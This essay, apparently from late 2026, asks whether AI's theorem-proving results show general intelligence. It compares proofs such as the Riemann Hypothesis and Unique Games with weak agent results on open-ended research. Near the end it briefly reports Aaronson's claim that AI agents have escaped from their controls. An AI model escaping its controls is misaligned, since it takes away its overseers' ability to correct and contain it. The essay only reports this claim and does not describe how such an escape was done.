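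In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on questions with no score to aim for. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personalities that language models adopt and the other about detecting when data no longer resembles what a model learned from. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional GPU time for experiments. Each paper's human authors then reviewed the agent's paper on the same question as they would a conference submission.

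One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. But the agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for logistics, such as a software bug and a deadline extension, and to ask for a clearer rewrite at the end. Nine of the 11 collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues asked beforehand had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

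The agents failed mostly through poor judgment. Their opening ideas resembled those of the human authors, but they dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the study.

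The evidence is thin, with only two papers. The reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat test on one paper, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, reproduced nearly all the failures, so a fault in the original software is a less likely explanation.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found a similar weakness in November. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR nevertheless titled its own report on this work *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

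### Is there a "growing chasm"?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on the study of the two unpublished papers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, AI as Normal Technology's summary of that study, offers the explanation that agents can improve steadily when they have a clear signal to follow. Making an existing AI system run faster provides such a signal, and companies already use agents for this task.

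If this is right, great skill at the verifiable parts of a job may do little to speed up the whole job. Suppose AI does the work that takes up half of a research project's time 100 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The project would still take 50.5% of its original time, making it slightly less than twice as fast.

Claude Opus 4.8 is a good example of the gap because different researchers tested it on all three kinds of work. The spending limit per task was the same for the conjectures and the freelance projects.

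| Task for Claude Opus 4.8 | Who or what checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 492 open conjectures about number sequences | Lean | settled 147, or 30% |
| Freelance projects | human evaluators | 8.3% as good as a professional's |
| Two research questions | authors of the original papers | both papers rejected |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, since nobody knows whether the average conjecture is as hard as the average freelance project. But most people would have expected a system that could settle so many open mathematical questions to do better at floor plans and advertisements.

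It is harder to show that the gap is growing, because the research study tested only two questions over a short period. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, has evidence over time. He checks forecasts of how long a task AI can complete against internal data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use it. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths estimated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

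However, his benchmark estimates are extrapolations, and task length may be a poor measure of difficulty outside coding, as it was for the freelance projects. The comparison is better evidence against one kind of forecast than for a growing gap in general.

The opposing view is that the same general models are getting better at both kinds of work, with open-ended work behind but improving fast. The strongest support comes from the freelance projects, which people judge and no program can mark reliably. The best score on them rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. Owen and Bye call progress towards automated AI research "exceptionally fast", despite the poor results in their own test. In February, a researcher at Epoch AI tried to hand over his job to AI, and it failed every task. By October, Hong and colleagues had removed one chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually did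 it acceptably on the first try.

Both readings could be correct, since AI can improve quickly at open-ended work and faster still at verifiable work. But "chasm" suggests a barrier, and the freelance scores make a permanent barrier unlikely. Narayanan himself allows that the agents' shortcomings in creativity and judgment could soon disappear. He expects people to keep essential work that is too hard to specify as a task, which would limit what AI can take over even after it becomes good at every task people can define.

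AI may catch up on open-ended work sooner if it can learn to judge that work. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later found, and the agent's own reviewer never recommended accepting a draft in 15 rounds of revision. If such reviewers are accurate, developers could use their verdicts as a training signal, much as they use Lean's. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Testing the AI reviewers' accuracy would require giving them good papers too.

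## Would harder theorems count where more Erdős problems do not?

Harder theorems can count for much more than extra Erdős problems, especially if they come from different fields or need new ideas. AI proved many such theorems in the second half of 2026. These proofs are good evidence that AI can invent mathematics as well as solve problems, but much weaker evidence that it has the other abilities Hassabis requires for AGI.

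### How much one more solved problem tells you

Hassabis's claim that it "doesn't matter how many Erdős problems you solve" is about evidence, and simple probability shows where it is right. A result is evidence that a system is general if a general system would be more likely to produce it than a narrow one. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the general system would be to produce it. Multiplying the earlier odds that the system is general by this ratio gives the updated odds.

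The numbers in this illustration are made up. Suppose the odds that a system is general are 1 to 4, which is a probability of 20%, and that a general system is 1.5 times as likely as a narrow one to solve a certain Erdős problem. After one success:

```
odds = 1/4 × 1.5 = 0.375
probability = 0.375 / (1 + 0.375) ≈ 27%
```

The nine successes are not independent, so the odds should not be multiplied by 1.5 for each one. Doing so would multiply them by 1.5⁹, or about 38, and wrongly give a probability of about 91%. A narrow theorem prover that can solve one problem about sets of whole numbers can probably solve others like it. After the first success, a second is therefore almost as likely from a narrow system as from a general one, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

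| Evidence | Odds | Probability that the system is general |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0.25 | 20% |
| one solved problem | 0.375 | 27% |
| nine, treated as independent | 9.6 | 91% |
| nine, with ratios of 1.5, 1.1 and then 1.01 for each of the rest | 0.44 | 31% |
| the same nine, plus a different kind of success with a ratio of 3 | 1.33 | 57% |

In this example, the one different success raises the probability by 26 points, while the eight extra Erdős problems raise it by only four.

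Failures also affect the odds. Suppose a general system would solve 3% of the 353 statements that AlphaProof Nexus tried and a narrow one would solve 2%. The ratio for a success is still 1.5, and the ratio for a failure is 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. If the results were independent, the 344 failures would multiply the odds by about 0.03 and cancel nearly all the effect of the nine successes, because the actual rate of 2.5% is halfway between the two predictions.

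Difficulty matters only if it makes success less likely for a narrow system than for a general one. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers is very hard for a person, but any computer can do it, so it is no evidence of general ability. The strength of the evidence also depends on which ability is in question. A proof with a new idea can be strong evidence that a system can invent mathematics but little evidence that it could manage an office.

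### Two famous conjectures that were false

On 20 May, the day before the first date on the AlphaProof Nexus paper, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. The conjecture is about how many pairs of n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing has slightly fewer than 2n such pairs, and rescaling the grid gives somewhat more. Erdős thought no arrangement could do much better, and that the number of pairs would grow more slowly than n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. The model's proof constructs sets with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some δ above zero, according to OpenAI's statement, quoted in tedsanders's discussion *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*.

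People supplied the question and checked the answer. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls the result the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and says it was innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Human mathematicians improved on it substantially within weeks. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who said it was the first result produced autonomously by AI that he found "exciting in itself".

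This is better evidence of invention than any of the nine AlphaProof Nexus results, since specialists had cared about the problem for 80 years. But a famous conjecture can be easier to refute than its fame suggests. If most experts believe it, they may spend more time trying to prove it than looking for a counterexample.

The Jacobian conjecture was also false. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map, which moves points using formulas made of sums and products, has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. The determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the polynomial map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it.

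Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on 20 July, in a casual post that gave Monash Lens' article *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* its title. He had used Claude Fable 5. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), which checked the counterexample in another proof language, reports that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the counterexample. Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

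Fable 5 helped with the counterexample but did much worse on freelance projects, AI research and Bloom's hard Erdős problems. A model can therefore help to settle a famous conjecture while still far from general, so a famous result can't have an enormous likelihood ratio for generality.

### What OpenAI proved about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. They are the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each. The problem is to determine whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can develop a singularity in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. At a singularity, a quantity such as speed becomes infinite.

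On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that blowup can happen. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, explains in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that the theorem applies to a three-dimensional fluid with a smooth starting flow and a smooth external force (Aaronson, 2026). An external force is a push such as gravity or a propeller. The prize problem allows a smooth external force, according to Quanta Magazine, so the theorem answers the official question. At the time, nobody knew whether a fluid could blow up without an external force.

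The strategy came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They build up a flow in stages by adding small, rapidly varying corrections. As Tao describes it, the existing flow amplifies each correction until the correction takes over, then the next stage begins. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had used this approach, with significant help from AI, to prove blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. They announced their result the day before OpenAI's, according to Guillen's *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (2026).

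Buckmaster and OpenAI disagree about how the two projects were related. But both accept that people supplied the basic approach, so the result is better evidence that AI can carry out an extremely difficult plan than that it can think of one. Aaronson writes that OpenAI also spent at least about $15 million on computing.

The written proof is 166 pages long, and there is also a Lean proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who report that the two proofs don't correspond. The Lean check therefore supports the theorem but doesn't show that the written argument is right.

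Alpöge and Buckmaster settled the case without an external force on 20 November, again with heavy use of AI. They followed one of the routes that experts had expected to work. They started with a computer approximation of a flow that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. With Matei Coiculescu, they also proved blowup for the Euler equations without an external force, and wrote that proof in a form people can read.

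### OpenAI's October release

In August an internal OpenAI model had already solved ten significant problems across mathematics and theoretical computer science, as Aaronson notes in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*. On 6 October OpenAI released several hundred more results. Aaronson (2026) counts 372 in *The Mathocalypse*, and Torres gives 377. Most came from a single prompt, so people supplied the questions and the existing literature but little guidance.

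One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. A unique game is a puzzle in which every point needs a colour and each link between two points has a rule by which the colour of one dictates the colour of the other. If a colouring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by trying each colour at one point and following the links. The conjecture is that, for puzzles with no such colouring and enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell those in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from those in which hardly any can. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

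Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. On the evening of the release, she texted him that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". In this field, a code spreads information over many symbols so that a few spot checks can reveal errors. The new code uses what she called a "crazy recursive construction" and is different from the long code and the short code that specialists already knew.

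Moshkovitz was impressed by the idea but not by the writing. The paper cited earlier work without explaining how it got around known impossibility results, and she needed an AI model to find and combine claims from different parts of it. She still thought a more natural proof might exist. These were the first impressions of someone who knew which ideas people had already tried. Human researchers had been making progress too, and three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone of their own as rumours of the AI proof spread, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

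The release was also more varied than a list of Erdős problems. It included faster ways to multiply matrices and whole numbers, and a proof that random choices add no power to a computer with very little memory. It also answered a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most specialists expected. A system that only repeated expectations from the literature would have been unlikely to find that answer.

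All the results, though, addressed precise questions that a proof could settle. Their variety is good evidence that the system's ability extends across much of mathematics, but much weaker evidence about work outside mathematics. After the first few dozen proofs, one more in a new branch probably adds little even to the evidence about mathematics.

### Two results on 26 October

Later that month, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle that asks whether n yes-or-no switches can be set to meet a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting can take 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods exist, but under the hypothesis even the best would need at least 2^(cn) steps on hard puzzles, for some fixed c above zero. For large enough n, the new method beats this limit however small c is.

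Many results in computer science had relied on the hypothesis, so here too the AI went against an assumption that experts were using. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October without human input. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). This suggests that people can easily understand at least some of AI's new ideas once they have seen them.

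On the same day, OpenAI released a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, counts this as another Millennium Prize problem, but the proof covers only half of the problem, by showing that the pure quantum theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The other half, known as the mass gap, is to show that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. That was still open in late November.

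Douglas, Gross and colleagues (November 2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, accepted the proof but said it didn't properly credit the earlier human work it rests on. That matters for judging the proof as evidence of AGI, as well as for the people who deserved credit. If most of the ideas were already in the literature, finishing the proof took great technical skill but less invention than its fame suggests.

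### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number x, roughly one number in ln(x) is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln(x) for every whole number x from 2 to a million predicts about 78,627 primes, and the actual count is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error in predicting the number of primes up to x is never larger than the square root of x times a slowly growing factor. For a million, the square root is 1,000.

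The Riemann Hypothesis is equivalent to saying that all the zeros that matter of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. In August, an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove this, but it did prove that at least 67.2% of those zeros are on the line, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). The previous best was at least 41.6%. By October, AI had also proved that none of them is more than 3/8 away from the line, Aaronson (2026) writes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. The best previous result was essentially that they are less than 1/2 away.

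On 20 November Alpöge released a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, which also covers the broader Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. It was about 17 million lines of Lean and came without a readable paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after confirming that the formal statement was right, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that a separate check of all 175,187 files found no errors.

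Alpöge contributed far more than a prompt. He worked with Claude for months and wanted to adapt an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used on a related problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. The argument needs an ingredient that is hard to find for whole numbers. Alpöge found a promising setting, and Claude suggested getting the ingredient from an extremely long chain of constructions called theta lifts. Alpöge says Claude was well ahead of him near the end.

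This makes the most famous theorem of the year awkward evidence. It was probably harder than anything in the October release, but an expert guided much of the work. It shows what a strong mathematician and Claude can do together, but a result from a single prompt is better evidence of what an AI can do by itself.

Another theorem soon followed when Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on 23 November that VP and VNP are different. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes this as a warm-up for proving that P and NP are different. The result compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant of a large table is easy to compute with additions and multiplications. The companies proved that the permanent is much harder, because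 the number of operations it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Since both companies' systems succeeded on the same day, the result was unlikely to be luck at one of them.

### Which results look like inventions?

All of these results answer questions that people had already asked, so none of them is the kind of new conjecture Hassabis asked for, like Riemann's. He also called solving Erdős problems "far, far from" a true invention, but some of the proofs contain ideas that would count as inventions if a person had come up with them.

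| Result | Main human contribution | Evidence of invention |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | the conjecture | strong: a link to a distant field |
| Jacobian | the question and some prompting | moderate: one surprising example |
| Navier–Stokes, with a force | the strategy | weak |
| Unique Games | the conjecture and earlier theory | strong: a new kind of code |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | the hypothesis | strong: a method that experts had assumed couldn't exist |
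| Yang–Mills, existence | much of the groundwork | weak |
| Riemann | the overall plan and months of guidance | moderate, until people understand the proof |

The Unique Games proof is the hardest to classify as either solving or inventing. Its code is a new mathematical object that mathematicians may be able to use elsewhere. If they do, it will have become a concept in its own right, as Galois's groups did on a much larger scale; otherwise it will look more like a clever trick.

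The Riemann proof is harder to judge because hardly anyone can follow it yet. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked the three results of 20 November by how well people had digested them and put Riemann last. On a very early look, he thought the proof used the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and on the Langlands program, which links number theory to other fields. If so, it wouldn't pass Sarnak's test, which requires a system to manage without theories people have already built.

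According to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), a written version of the proof would run to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge had first put it at more than 250,000 but later said this was a joke and most of the material was probably unnecessary. Rubinstein began a readable guide with the help of AI. By 22 November it had 265 pages and still relied on 13 unproved assumptions taken from the Lean version. The proof could turn out to contain either one beautiful idea and a huge amount of routine work or many new ideas, and Lean would accept it in both cases.

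### What people concluded about general capability

Many people responded by discussing credit, jobs and the future of mathematics, and said little about whether AI is general. Aaronson made the strongest claim on that question, writing after the Navier–Stokes announcement in September that the singularity "has already started" but was very unevenly distributed.

He argues that in 2006 even sceptics would have agreed to panic if AI agents escaped from their controls and AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. Both have happened, so he thinks those sceptics should now change their minds. It is good practice to decide in advance what evidence would be persuasive, because people who don't can explain away any result.

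But they may also have learned something since 2006 that changes the likelihood ratio. Back then, it was reasonable to think that only a system with broad human abilities could settle such a problem. By 2026, some models could do research mathematics but couldn't reliably count coffee mugs in a picture. Proving a hard theorem is therefore weaker evidence of general ability than it would have seemed in 2006. Besides mathematics, Aaronson's case includes escaped agents and the pace of progress.

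*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Deep Blue's 1997 win over Garry Kasparov showed that a machine could win at chess without being able to do anything else. A language model such as Fable 5 is much broader than Deep Blue, but the evidence for its breadth comes from the other things it does, not from its theorems.

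The mathematician Kit Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". Even if he is right, AI may not have overtaken humans in easier ones, because what people find difficult is a poor guide to what models can do.

Tao has been more careful to talk only about mathematics. In September he and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The paper states that language models can solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics, but objects to companies using such problems as benchmarks. In his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao set aside the debate about what AI can do and asked what mathematical research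 is for.

Tim Gowers, another Fields Medallist, called the unit distance result "a milestone in AI mathematics", according to Ars Technica. He was later part of the group that advised OpenAI to release its October results. Both men were judging the mathematics, and their praise for the proofs is not an endorsement of the claim that AGI has arrived.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and mathematician at the DeepMind Institute and Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes two views of mathematical progress. In the "checklist model", progress means solving the major problems that people have listed. In the "generative encounter model", it is open-ended and depends on human purposes, desires and experience. AI's achievements in 2026 look overwhelming on the first view, but on the second, mathematics would be unfinished even if every listed problem were solved. Her distinction is about mathematics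 rather than AGI, but it helps explain why people who agree about every proof can disagree about what AI has achieved.

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede are more dismissive, arguing in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. By that standard, millions of lines of unread Lean aren't yet a proof. This is a reasonable view of what mathematicians want, but a weak argument about capability. A system that reliably settles questions nobody else can settle has a remarkable ability, whether or not its output is called a proof. People may also come to understand the same argument later, without the AI doing anything more.

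Marcus's position is easier to connect to AGI, because he helped write the definition that scores AI out of 100. AI already had full marks for mathematics under that definition in 2025, so even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't raise its mathematics score. A critic like Marcus can therefore accept every theorem of 2026 and still consistently deny that AI is general.

### What Hassabis's argument can absorb

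None of these results refutes Hassabis's argument about AGI. Even a solution to P versus NP, which Aaronson calls the "Final Boss" of the problems people have cared about, would not refute it, because proving a theorem cannot show that a system has every human ability.

Hassabis's position can still be refuted. An AI that passed the Einstein test, or did well in a blind comparison of new conjectures, would undermine his claim that AI lacks true creativity. His broader claim that AI is nowhere near AGI would be refuted only if the same system also had the other abilities he listed at Davos.

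Hassabis's comparison with "true invention" is harder to defend in late 2026 than it was in January. The later results don't show that he was wrong about the systems that existed then, but anyone who repeats the remark now has to explain why a new kind of code, or an algorithm that experts had assumed was impossible, isn't an invention. They could answer that invention means choosing the question, but the dispute would then be about a definition rather than what AI can do.

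Hassabis's point about solving many Erdős problems would still hold if AlphaProof Nexus had solved 90 instead of nine, but it does not extend to every mathematical result. Someone who in January gave AI little chance of inventing anything should have raised that estimate a lot by December, and their estimate of its general ability by much less.

How much harder theorems would count depends on what else the same systems can do. The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture and the one that Alpöge used for the Riemann hypothesis weren't available to the public. Outsiders could check their proofs, but they couldn't give the same models a bathroom to design or a research project to run. Tests like these would be better evidence of whether the models are general than another hundred theorems would.
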